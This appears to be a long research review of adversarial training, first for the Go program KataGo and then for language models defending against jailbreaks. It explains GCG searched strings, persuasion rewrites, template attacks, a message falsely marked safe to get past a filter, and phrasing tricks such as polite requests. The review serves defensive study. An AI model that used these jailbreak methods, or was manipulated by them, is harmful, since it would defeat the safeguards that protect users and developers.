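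The oblong attack also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against that network. So its success didn't depend on a quirk of the May version. More than a year of training on loops had largely failed to cover this kind of loop, and the extra positions added in February didn't cover it either.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover a narrow set of attacks, so Tseng and colleagues also tried repeatedly attacking and retraining the program. They started with the 2022 KataGo network as the defender and the original cyclic adversary as the attacker. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender on games that were 18% against the latest attacker and 82% against itself, so that it would keep its general skill. They then froze the defender and trained the attacker against it.

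Every defender quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier attackers, which the researchers attribute to training data that still contained games from all the previous rounds. But the defenders rarely won every game, even though the attackers played weak, degenerate Go. The defenders also stayed vulnerable when they searched very little.

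No defender trained against the ninth attacker, so it served as a test of the final defender. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Because this attacker came from a line that had trained against the defender in every round, Tseng and colleagues also trained two new attackers that had never played the earlier defenders. One of them won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender. It also used a loop, but left many of its own stones open to immediate capture. The final defender could have saved itself by capturing one of them.

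These percentages understate the attack's compute relative to the adversarial training, because they also count the compute used to teach KataGo Go. That initial training took about 21,700 of the final defender's total of about 28,300 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). The nine rounds of adversarial training used 282 GPU-days to train the defenders and about 4,100 to train the attackers they faced after the original one. The new attacker's 1,401 GPU-days is just under a third of that sum. The ratio is still discouraging for the defender, since an attacker needs only one method that works.

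The adversarial training also made the program worse at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the 2022 network that the researchers started from beat the final defender in 66% of games. The researchers had accepted some loss of strength in exchange for robustness. Their training procedure resulted in that trade, but the rules of Go may not require it.

### A different network architecture

KataGo and the other leading programs of the time used convolutional networks, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Such a network might easily learn to follow a group step by step without detecting that it has returned to the start. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, can relate distant parts of the board directly. If convolution were the cause of the problem, a transformer should not have had it.

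Tseng and colleagues trained a Go-playing transformer from scratch, using only self-play. At 32,768 visits, it won two of three games against professionals, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as just short of superhuman. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original cyclic adversary, which amateurs can beat and which had never played against it. After the researchers retrained that adversary, it won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits.

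This network had no adversarial training, so the result helps explain where the weakness comes from but doesn't show how well a repair generalises. It rules out convolution as the sole cause, though a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may never explore the positions in which it misjudges groups.

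### What the defenders learned

The table lists the results of Wang and colleagues alongside those of Tseng and colleagues. The last column gives the compute used to train each attacker as a share of the compute used to train the network it attacked.

| Network | Attacker | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at deeper search | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | – | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) | 10% |
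| May 2023, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic | – | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) | 13% |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) | 13% |
| May 2024, hand-made positions | Oblong cyclic | – | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | – | 59% | 42% (65,536 visits) | 26% |
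| After nine rounds | New cyclic, leaves stones exposed | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic, opens by passing | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

Adversarial training did have effects beyond the attacks it used. None of the later attackers matched the original's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits, and the two that started without access to the earlier defenders won almost no games at that depth. The research organisation FAR.AI reports in *Beyond the Board*, its summary of the work, that new attacks took more compute to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo. One of the retrained cyclic attackers also made nearly the same shape inside its loop in every game. Tseng and colleagues think this suggests that training had narrowed the range of attacks that work.

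The protection at deep search is hard to measure, though, because attackers improve erratically during training. The original cyclic adversary improved very little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. An attacker that has stopped improving may be close to a similar jump, so a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits doesn't mean the defender is nearly safe there. The ninth attacker's 59% win rate shows that effective attacks existed at that depth. With little search, the final defender was if anything easy to attack. The first of the new attackers was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, which was less training than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit the undefended network.

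None of the defenders learned the general idea of a loop. The attackers in successive rounds varied the size and position of the loop and the shape of the stones inside it. A human player who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, because the same answer works every time, which is to capture the inner group before the loop is captured. The defenders had to learn each variation more or less separately, so the result was mostly a local patch, even within a single attack family.

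There is also some evidence for this inside the network. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete loop and one with a broken loop. The activity differed sharply in a few channels of one layer. They then compared the original network with an adversarially trained one on the complete loop and found a similar pattern of differences in the same place. Adversarial training may have adjusted the part of the network that responds to loops without changing much else. The comparison is small, and they present it as a lead for further work.

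The hand-written rule about passing removed every win that depended on premature passing, because its author could state exactly what had to be prevented. A rule for judging every group that loops back on itself would be harder to write, so the developers had to rely on training.

Tseng and colleagues still think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Repairing the network against any fixed attack took little compute. The main obstacle was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. They therefore propose faster ways of generating varied attacks, including searching for changes to a network's internal activity instead of playing out whole games. They also suggest training with a population of opponents, and defences that keep updating while an attacker is learning to exploit them.

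The main weakness of the nine rounds as a test of the general-change view is probably that the attackers varied so little. Each was a retrained version of the one before, and all of them used a loop. Someone who expects broad adversarial training to produce a general repair could fairly say that nobody has tried it on Go. But the experiment still counts against the idea that a few rounds with a persistent attacker will be enough.

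### KataGo since 2024

In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples. But he calls the underlying research problem "still unsolved". The safety of a group can depend on how many liberties each side has, which ones they share, the sizes of the eyes, and whether three or four groups are fighting at once. These factors combine in so many ways that some configuration with a large enough loop will still defeat the network. Wu says people usually grasp the idea after a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of nearly every combination.

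If he is right, the larger collection of attacks that Tseng and colleagues propose would have to be enormous and include much more than loops. Wu describes a famous problem from the early 1700s in which more than a dozen connected stones are open to immediate capture, but taking them at the wrong moment loses the game. Ordinary Go programs misjudge it badly. After he trained a network for a week on games that all began from that position, it found promising moves that he hadn't seen in earlier human analysis. The network could learn a rare position well once its training concentrated on it, but it couldn't work out the position from ordinary games.

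The KataGo project has also changed its architecture, and had released a transformer network by August 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says the new network plays significantly better and misreads complicated fights less often, but doesn't mention cyclic groups in its announcement. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that the new one is immune, but the win rates from 2022 to 2024 don't apply to it because it is a different and stronger network.

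### Misjudging the board and having conflicting preferences

An agent can make a bad choice because it has misjudged its situation or because its preferences conflict. KataGo lost because it misjudged where positions were heading. Wang and colleagues tracked its estimated chance of winning during games against the cyclic adversary. The estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. KataGo had been choosing moves that would have been sensible if its group had been safe.

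The attackers won less often when KataGo searched more, which fits the same diagnosis. More search improves KataGo's estimates of where its moves lead but doesn't change its objective.

A novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice. This is a cycle in who beats whom, not in KataGo's preferences. KataGo scores the positions it could reach on a single scale and favours those with higher scores, which rules out circular preferences among a fixed set of options. Its scores are sometimes badly wrong, and they change as it searches, but its objective is always to win. So a program with a single coherent objective lost 97% of its games to an opponent that a beginner can beat. This is a clear case of Bales's point that coherent preferences don't protect an agent from most kinds of exploitation.

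The Go experiments test whether a network that keeps losing to variations on one trick learns to defend against the trick in general. The results fairly strongly support the view that it learns only local patches, at least for networks trained by self-play and attacked by one method. The experiments can't test whether exploitation makes preferences coherent, because KataGo had no conflicting preferences to repair.

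How far this applies to language models depends on the type of jailbreak. Gaps in the coverage of safety training are much like KataGo's trouble with unusual loops. But role-play exploits a conflict between following instructions and refusing, which has no counterpart in KataGo.

Language models also start with an advantage over KataGo, which has seen little except its own games and can't be told in words what a loop is. A language model has read a lot of human writing, probably including discussions of deception and jailbreaks, so it may already have the concept needed for a general fix. Adversarial training would then only have to connect that concept to refusal, which should take far fewer examples than teaching it from scratch. However, people attacking a language model can write any text they like and don't have to win a whole game.

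KataGo also has to find a good move in every position, whereas a chat model can refuse. A chat model could therefore resist unfamiliar attacks much better than the Go programs did, even if it understood those attacks no better.

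## Language models trained on machine-searched attacks

In the nine-round Go experiment, finding the attacks took far more compute than training the defenders on them. Developers who train a language model against a live attacker face the same problem. The best-known search program, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), searches for a string of tokens that, when added to the end of a harmful request, makes the model comply. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that GCG needs about 20 minutes on a powerful graphics processor to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion weights. Training needs a large supply of attacks, so researchers have looked for ways to make them with less compute. Each of these methods also changes $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes the attacker may make.

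### Searched strings

GCG starts with a harmful request, an arbitrary string after it, and a target reply such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". It uses gradients to estimate which single-token swaps in the string would make the target reply more probable. It tests the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. The finished string usually looks like gibberish. The attacker may append any string of a fixed length:

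$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{string}}(x)=\{\,x\oplus s \;:\; s\in\mathcal{V}^k\,\}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text, $\mathcal{V}$ is the model's vocabulary and $k$ is the number of added tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and $k=10$, there are about $10^{45}$ possible strings of added tokens, so any search covers only a tiny fraction of them.

*HarmBench* introduced a training method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which saves time by reusing attacks. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each training step it picks eight, improves them against the current model with five steps of GCG, and trains the model on the result. Every 50 training steps it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The training loss for an attack prompt $x'$ has two parts:

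$$L_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-p(t\mid x')\big),\qquad L_{\text{toward}}=-\log p(r\mid x')$$

The first loss rises with the probability of the harmful target $t$, from about 0.1 at 10% to about 2.3 at 90%. The second loss falls as a fixed refusal $r$ becomes more probable. R2D2 adds a third loss from ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful.

Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an openly available model, with R2D2 for 500 steps. GCG succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against the resulting model, compared with about 30% for Llama 2 13B, the next most resistant model they tested. The R2D2 model also resisted every attack in the benchmark better than Zephyr 7B, a similar chat model without the attack training. Its advantage was smaller against attacks that look nothing like searched strings, such as PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until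 the target complies. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that broad protection may require training on several different kinds of attack.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that the same model refused the request "Tell me a story" but explained how to build a bomb when the user asked politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. Politeness should not affect whether a model explains bomb-making, so letting it change the answer is a failure of answer invariance. Refusing to tell a story is also a failure of rule consistency. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed a similar sensitivity to phrasing in the models they trained themselves.

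### Attacks inside the network

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its embedding. The model's layers then transform these lists into further lists, called activations. An attacker can change embeddings by any amount instead of having to swap whole tokens, so gradient methods find a damaging change in a few steps.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained models against such changes. Their attacker may shift each token's embedding by a limited distance:

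$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{embed}}(x)=\{\,E(x)+\delta \;:\; \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon \text{ for every token } i\,\}$$

$E(x)$ stands for the embeddings of the request, $\delta_i$ for the shift to token $i$, and $\epsilon$ for the limit, which they set at 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. Each attack takes ten gradient steps. By their count, an R2D2 attack takes about 128 times as much computation, and a whole R2D2 training run at least 299 times as much.

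Most shifted embeddings don't correspond to any text a person could type, but Xhonneux and colleagues found that training against them still made all four of the small models they tested more resistant to typed attacks on average. PAIR still often succeeded against two of them, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B. They also trained one model with a variant of their procedure that left out the attacks. Its robustness didn't improve, so the gains came from the attacks and not just from extra practice at refusing.

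*MIXAT* (2025) adds rewritten requests to this method. A language model first rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the attacker then shifts the embeddings of the rewrite:

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{mix}}(x)=\{\,E(x')+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

$\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewrites of the plain request $x$. Small shifts to a rewrite's embeddings can reach points that small shifts to the plain request's embeddings can't. By default, about half the training batches start from rewrites and the rest from plain requests.

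Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper, adding a shift $\delta$ to the activations $h_\ell(x)$ at one or more hidden layers $\ell$:

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{latent}}(x)=\{\,h_\ell(x)+\delta \;:\; \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon\,\}$$

The hope is that attacks with very different wording produce similar activations, so that one repair at the level of activations could stop many of them. Xhonneux and colleagues mention that an early version of this approach sometimes helped models forget hidden triggers planted in their training data, a fault quite different from a jailbreak.

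Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, simulate jailbroken activations without using any jailbreak prompts. Their method looks for directions which, when added to the activations at an early layer, cause a large change at a later layer that is similar across prompts. A penalty keeps the directions different from one another. Many of them turn a refusal into compliance. Out of 512 directions found in Mistral 7B, an average of 267 jailbroke any given harmful request. The attacker's permitted set is

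$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{sim}}(x)=\{\,h(x)+Rv \;:\; v\in V\,\}$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation for a request the model refuses, $V$ is the set of directions and $R$ is a fixed distance. During training, the attacker adjusts $V$ to find activations that the current defence corrects poorly, and the defence trains on those.

The defence is a small separate network that gives each activation a score $f(h)$, with higher scores for refusals. While the chat model is running, the defence moves its activations a few steps in the direction that raises the score fastest, with step size $\eta$:

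$$h \leftarrow h+\eta\,\nabla f(h)$$

Training keeps $f$ nearly flat around harmless requests, so the defence should barely change their activations. The chat model's own weights stay fixed. The defence is therefore much like the separate check that could improve refusals without affecting a model's other preferences.

### Which attacks still worked

*MIXAT* compares most of these methods on Zephyr-7B with the same 40 harmful requests. Columns show what each model trained against, and rows show what it was tested with. The figures are attack success rates in per cent, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of harmless *XSTest* questions the model answered.

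| Tested with | No attack training | Searched strings (R2D2) | Embedding shifts | Activation shifts | Rewrites only | Rewrites with embedding shifts (MixAT) | MixAT plus searched strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 85 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 17.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Searched strings (GCG) | 85 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 55 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Rewrites by set strategies (PAP) | 87.5 | 65 | 40 | 30 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
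| Rewrites refined against the model (PAIR) | 97.5 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 27.5 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Rewrites refined by tree search (TAP) | 85 | 15 | 42.5 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Templates evolved by search (AutoDAN) | 90 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-written templates | 100 | 45 | 5 | 15 | 57.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Human multi-turn conversations | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
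| At least one of the attacks | 100 | 77.5 | 70 | 52.5 | 77.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Harmless questions answered | 98.8 | 33.6 | 50.8 | 38.4 | 94 | 74 | 56.4 |

Each rate is based on 40 requests, so one success changes it by 2.5 points. The R2D2 model started from Mistral 7B, not Zephyr, so the first column is a comparison for it rather than its rate before adversarial training. For activation shifts, the table uses the more robust of two models the researchers trained with the published code.

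Training on rewrites alone is the clearest example of protection against some attacks but not others. It nearly eliminated successes by the rewriting attack used in training and cut PAIR's success rate from 97.5% to 15%, but GCG still succeeded on 55% of requests. On two other models it hardly affected GCG, whose success rate went from 47.5% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B and from 70% to 67.5% on Qwen2.5 14B. Training on embedding shifts had almost the opposite effect. It made Zephyr much harder to attack with searched strings and human-written templates, but rewriting attacks still succeeded on about 40% of requests. On Llama 3 8B, it gave no protection against PAIR or TAP.

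The rate for "at least one of the attacks" matters because an attacker can try several. Against the model trained on embedding shifts, searched strings succeeded on only 5% of requests, but at least one attack succeeded on 70%. MixAT lowered this figure to 15%. Human-written templates and searched strings mostly failed against it, even though its training had included neither. Adding searched strings to the training lowered the figure to 7.5%, but training then took nearly eight times as long.

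MixAT's results are the best evidence here for a general change, but the trained models also refuse many harmless questions. After MixAT training, Zephyr answered 74% of the harmless questions, down from 98.8%. Llama 3 8B fell from 98% to 40%, and Qwen2.5 32B from 98.8% to 47.2%. Such a model is partly like the agent that avoids exploitation by turning down most trades. Zephyr still answered 94% of the harmless questions when trained on rewrites alone, but more kinds of attack worked on it.

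Chen and colleagues also trained an existing defence, which shifts activations, on examples from a growing number of attack families and measured how far its protection extended. On Mistral 7B, training on GCG alone lowered PAIR's score from 62.9% with no defence to 38.5%. Adding AutoDAN and then GPTFuzz, which produces jailbreak templates automatically, lowered it only slightly further, to 37.5% and then 35.7%. Once training covered all six families, including PAIR, the score fell to 7.8%.

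Their own defence, which used no jailbreaks in training, lowered the average score across the six families on Mistral 7B from 59.7% to 5.3%, but over-refusal on borderline questions rose from 1.7% to 20.7%. The attack scores come from a grading model that rates how precise and harmful each reply is, so they aren't directly comparable with the success rates in the table.

Chen and colleagues also retested latent adversarial training, which lowered the average score on Mistral 7B to 6.7%, with 32.3% over-refusal. This is better robustness than the results in *MIXAT* would suggest. The method seems sensitive to training details. In *MIXAT*, at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests to a publicly released Llama 3 8B model trained this way. The figure was 67.5% for a version that the *MIXAT* researchers trained themselves with the published code.

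Two studies disagree more sharply about R2D2 and training on embedding shifts. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against their own embedding-trained version of Zephyr. *MIXAT* reports 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for the released version of the embedding-trained model. Both studies used 40 *HarmBench* requests, and differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking, may be one cause, since Xhonneux and colleagues found that it strongly affects how often R2D2 refuses. These results don't establish which method resists rewriting better, but in both studies some attacks succeeded against each method.

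These models all have at most 32 billion weights and date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current commercial systems. The experiments measured refusal and general ability, so they can't show whether adversarial training affected the models' preferences.

### Poor generalisation or a flaw in the computation

A short forum post by Pfau, *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, suggests why protection might work against some attacks and not others. It distinguishes two kinds of exploit. Generalisation attacks use situations where training didn't settle the right behaviour. For example, ordinary questions and answers don't determine how a model should respond to a user who says someone will kill them unless they build a bomb. Cognition attacks exploit the network's own computation. Its circuits are useful on normal inputs, but someone with enough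 control over the input can combine them so that they misfire. The post's examples include GCG strings and requests written in base-64, which encodes text as letters and digits.

Pfau expects more varied training data to reduce generalisation attacks steadily, but is less sure about its effect on cognition attacks. Rewording or filtering the input should help against many cognition attacks, since a small change can break a carefully searched string, but not against generalisation attacks, because the bomb threat still makes sense when reworded.

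If these are separate problems, training against one should do little about the other. The results of training on rewrites alone fit this well, since GCG still worked on Zephyr more than half the time and the training had almost no effect on it in two other models. R2D2 fits in part, because it stopped the searched strings but PAP still succeeded on 65% of requests. Other results don't fit. R2D2 also cut PAIR's success rate to 7.5% in the same comparison, and training against embedding shifts, which attack the network's computation directly, cut the success rate of human-written templates from 100% to 5%. Over-refusal may explain some of this protection, because the R2D2 model answered only a third of the harmless questions and the embedding-trained model only half.

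It is also hard to tell from a prompt which fault it exploits. Pfau counts base-64 requests as cognition attacks, while NIST lists encodings among the inputs that safety training failed to cover, which would make them generalisation attacks. A single prompt might exploit both faults. The distinction is about why attacks work, but the table groups them by how people or programs make them, so it can only test the distinction roughly.

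### Larger models and the cost of defence

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) examines whether larger models are harder to attack. It mostly studies classifiers, which are language models adapted to choose between two labels, such as spam and not spam. An attack succeeds if it changes a correct label to a wrong one, so nobody has to judge whether a reply is harmful. The models had between 7.6 million and about 14 billion weights.

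Without adversarial training, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, GCG fooled the smallest model almost every time and a model with about 12 billion weights less than 20% of the time. But in spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no visible difference.

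The evidence on chat models is also mixed. *HarmBench* found no relation between size and robustness within model families, for models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Howe and colleagues found that larger models resisted attacks better among Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They attribute this to the models' earlier safety training, because larger models learn more from the same number of examples.

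Adversarial training had a much more reliable effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute overall, because each round uses more.

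The researchers then tested the trained models on attacks not used in training. Training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker program that builds its attack strings token by token. The researchers also tested GCG with the string moved from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, models of every size lost most of their protection, although the researchers ran this test only once because it takes a lot of compute. This resembles the Go programs that learned to beat one kind of loop and then lost to another.

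FAR.AI's earlier account of the project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, offers the possible explanation that a large model might learn to ignore the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. This rule would stop any odd string at the end of a prompt but not the same string at the beginning.

The earlier account based the idea that larger models cope better with changes in the attack on a test of models trained against random strings and then tested against GCG. Only the larger models benefited from the training. The later paper covers a wider range of sizes and reports the reverse for this test. Attack success against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models improved less. The advantage of size therefore depends on the attacks used in training and testing, although Howe and colleagues still judge that larger models generally cope better when the attack changes.

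Howe and colleagues also asked how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender does more adversarial training. For every model size, the attacker needed a proportionally smaller increase in compute than the defender. The relation can be written as $A\propto D^{s}$, where $A$ is the attacker's compute, $D$ is the defender's, and $s$ is less than 1. If $s$ were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, an attacker could offset a fourfold increase in the defender's compute by doubling its own. The exponent doesn't show which side uses more compute overall. The defender did even worse against an attack that it hadn't trained on.

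As the models grew, attacks also needed more compute relative to defence. If that trend continues, defenders of very large models could have the advantage. This is an extrapolation from classifiers and one kind of attack, and Howe and colleagues present it as conditional. Producing training attacks with GCG also takes a lot of compute, so methods that need less, such as embedding shifts, might improve the defender's position.

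### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Adaptive attacks vary in strength. An attacker may run an existing search program against the defended model, and may also redesign the search to get around the defence. In the table, the human-written templates are a fixed set, while GCG, PAIR and TAP search against the model under test. None of these attacks was designed to get around a particular defence.

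Chen and colleagues measured how much difference this makes for their own defence on Mistral 7B. Ordinary GCG attacks scored 7.1%. The score rose to 12.6% when the search ran with the defence switched on, and to 15.5% when it also looked for strings that were hard for the defence to correct. The defence was still valuable, since GCG scored 63.3% without it, but the first test made attacks look less than half as effective as they could be. Chen and colleagues adapted only GCG in this way, so an adaptive version of PAIR might score even higher.

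Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute, both before and after adversarial training, so a low success rate may partly reflect limited compute. A low average rate can also miss the risk from repeated sampling. *MIXAT* drew ten replies to each harmful prompt and increased the randomness of the model's word choice. The average success rate hardly changed, but the chance that at least one of the ten was harmful went up.

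Fixed attacks are also less effective as training data. One *MIXAT* experiment generated all the attacks in advance on the original model instead of updating them during training. The share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr (the paper's main table gives 15% instead of 12.5%) and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. This supports updating the attacks during training, but doesn't show that the resulting change in the model is general.

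Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that the field risks repeating an old mistake. In earlier research, mainly on image classifiers, adaptive attackers defeated more than 50 published defences. Schwinn and colleagues expect fewer weak defences to be exposed this way for language models, because strong attacks on these models take much more computing and human effort. A weak defence could therefore keep its good reputation because nobody has tested it properly.

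They also point to problems with measuring success. People may disagree about whether a reply is harmful, and the language models often used as judges can be unreliable. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the number of tokens a model generates during testing could change reported success rates by up to 30% under older scoring methods.

Schwinn and colleagues propose using simpler tests alongside realistic ones. For example, researchers could train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a secret input. They would then know that a successful attack exists, so if a search program failed to find it, the failure would show a weakness in the program. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that such tests could miss tricks that work on real systems. People, rather than automated attacks, discovered that a polite request, or one phrased in the past tense, can get past many models' refusals.

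Their review also reports that human attackers still outperform automated ones, which often fail even against undefended models. The evidence for these training methods therefore has a serious gap, because none of it comes from tests with human multi-turn conversations. A person can change tactics after each reply, and the attacks that succeed this way may look very different from the searched strings or rewritten requests.

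## Language models trained on examples of known jailbreaks

A developer who monitors a deployed chat model will eventually see prompts that jailbreak it, and can train on them without having to search for attacks. The permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ is then a list of attacks that have already happened, and the value of the training depends on how well its effect generalizes to attacks that nobody has tried yet.

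### One example of each attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each one's whole class after seeing a few examples, rather than aim for a defence that withstands every jailbreak.

The tests covered six kinds of attack. PAIR uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request. ReNeLLM hides the request inside a task such as completing a Python script. Skeleton Key prompts the model to add a warning to harmful content instead of refusing. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with invented examples of the model complying. Crescendo leads the conversation towards the forbidden topic over several turns, and Cipher encodes the request.

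A handful of examples is too few to train on, so Peng and colleagues used a language model to generate more. They gave it one successful jailbreak and asked it to summarise the strategy, then write a new prompt that used the same strategy for a different harmful purpose. They did this 1,000 times for each kind of attack.

They built five defences from this material. The most effective one leaves the chat model unchanged and fine-tunes a separate model with 8 billion weights, Llama Guard 2, to screen each prompt before it reaches the chat model. Given one example of each kind of attack, this filter cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on altered versions of them, averaged over three chat models. The share of originally successful attacks that still worked was small in both cases, but about 16 times as large for the altered versions.

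Much of the protection came from training on variations of the original examples. When Peng and colleagues trained the filter on repeated copies of the originals, 12% of attacks (new and altered combined) still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they trained it on 1,000 variations of each.

Another of the five defences used a language model to write regular expressions, which match particular patterns of characters. From a single example of each kind, these also cut the success of fresh attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions. Matching characters is about as narrow as a fix can be. Since both defences started from the same examples, how broadly a defence works evidently depends on the learning method as well as the examples.

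However, the altered attacks were not very different from the originals. The altered many-shot attack used more examples, and the altered cipher attack used Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher or numeric character codes. The altered PAIR attack added translated words, misspellings and random characters, all of which ReNeLLM already used. Peng and colleagues always gave the defences an example of every kind of attack, so their figures don't measure how well the defences would work against a seventh kind. Chen and colleagues left PAIR out when they trained an activation-shifting defence only on strings found by search, and PAIR kept about 60% of its original score.

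The experiment also can't show whether a chat model becomes more consistent, because the chat models' weights never changed. A prompt that got past the filter would reach the same model as before. The filter is also a language model, and attackers can include text aimed at it. Many-shot prompts got past the original version only after the researchers added a note to each message saying the message was safe.

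Peng and colleagues expect their approach to work best where a single failure does little damage, because developers can start fixing a weakness only after a jailbreak has succeeded.

### New attacks from old parts

The altered PAIR attack combined two attacks that the filter's training already covered. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that most new jailbreaks, like this one, mainly recombine "adversarial skills" from earlier attacks. A Crescendo conversation in base-64, for example, combines gradual escalation with encoding.

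The study analysed 32 attack papers published over two years. An automated pipeline extracts the skills that the attacks use. Because different papers often describe much the same trick, the pipeline then compresses the skills into a smaller dictionary of basic ones. Language models write a readable description of each basic skill.

The dictionary is "sparse", which means that a few entries should be enough to describe any one attack. The standard way to write this in mathematics is

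$$a\;\approx\;\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j\,d_j,\qquad \text{with most } c_j=0$$

Here $a$ is a list of numbers that represents an attack, $d_1,\dots,d_m$ are the dictionary's entries in the same form, and $c_j$ is the amount of entry $j$ in the attack. An attack that needs only two or three entries recombines known parts, while one that no small selection of entries comes close to contains something new.

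Dabas and colleagues found that a few earlier skills could explain attacks that the dictionary had not covered, and that the explanations kept improving as the dictionary covered more skills. The second finding is limited evidence, because adding entries to a dictionary normally can't make its descriptions worse. If the improvement levelled off, that would be stronger evidence, since it would suggest a limited stock of skills. Broad entries may also fit almost any attack. For example, "adds misleading context" would cover most jailbreaks, including ones that a defence trained on other misleading contexts would miss.

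Dabas and colleagues based their training method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training, on the hypothesis. It trains the model on varied combinations of skills from the dictionary instead of on separate attacks. They report that it makes models substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including ones spread over several turns, while over-refusal stays low. They also found that covering more skills mattered, not just adding more data.

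This is a middle case between the local-patch and general-change views. Suppose the dictionary had 40 skills. They would form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, too many to patch one at a time as new attacks appear. A model that learned to see through each of the 40 skills wherever it occurred could resist all of these combinations. This is like scoring each option instead of repairing every circular triple, except that here the model has learned a list of ways to disguise a request.

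Such a model would do very well on the test that most clearly separates the two views, leaving one attack family out of training. Its success would depend on the left-out family using the same skills as the others. A harder test would use an attack that depends on a skill missing from the training set. The Go programs faced a similar test with the gift attack. Training on every possible shape of loop might have stopped every cyclic attack, but the gift attack used no loop.

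Attack papers may make recombination of known techniques look more common than it is, because researchers build on one another's work. An automated search doesn't build on earlier papers in this way, and it can find a gibberish string that works for reasons no dictionary of human-readable skills describes.

Training a model on every skill used in jailbreaks need not change its preferences. If the model learns to recognise a poisoner's request in 40 different disguises, it has only become better at identifying who is asking and why.

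### Fifteen harmful requests and no jailbreaks

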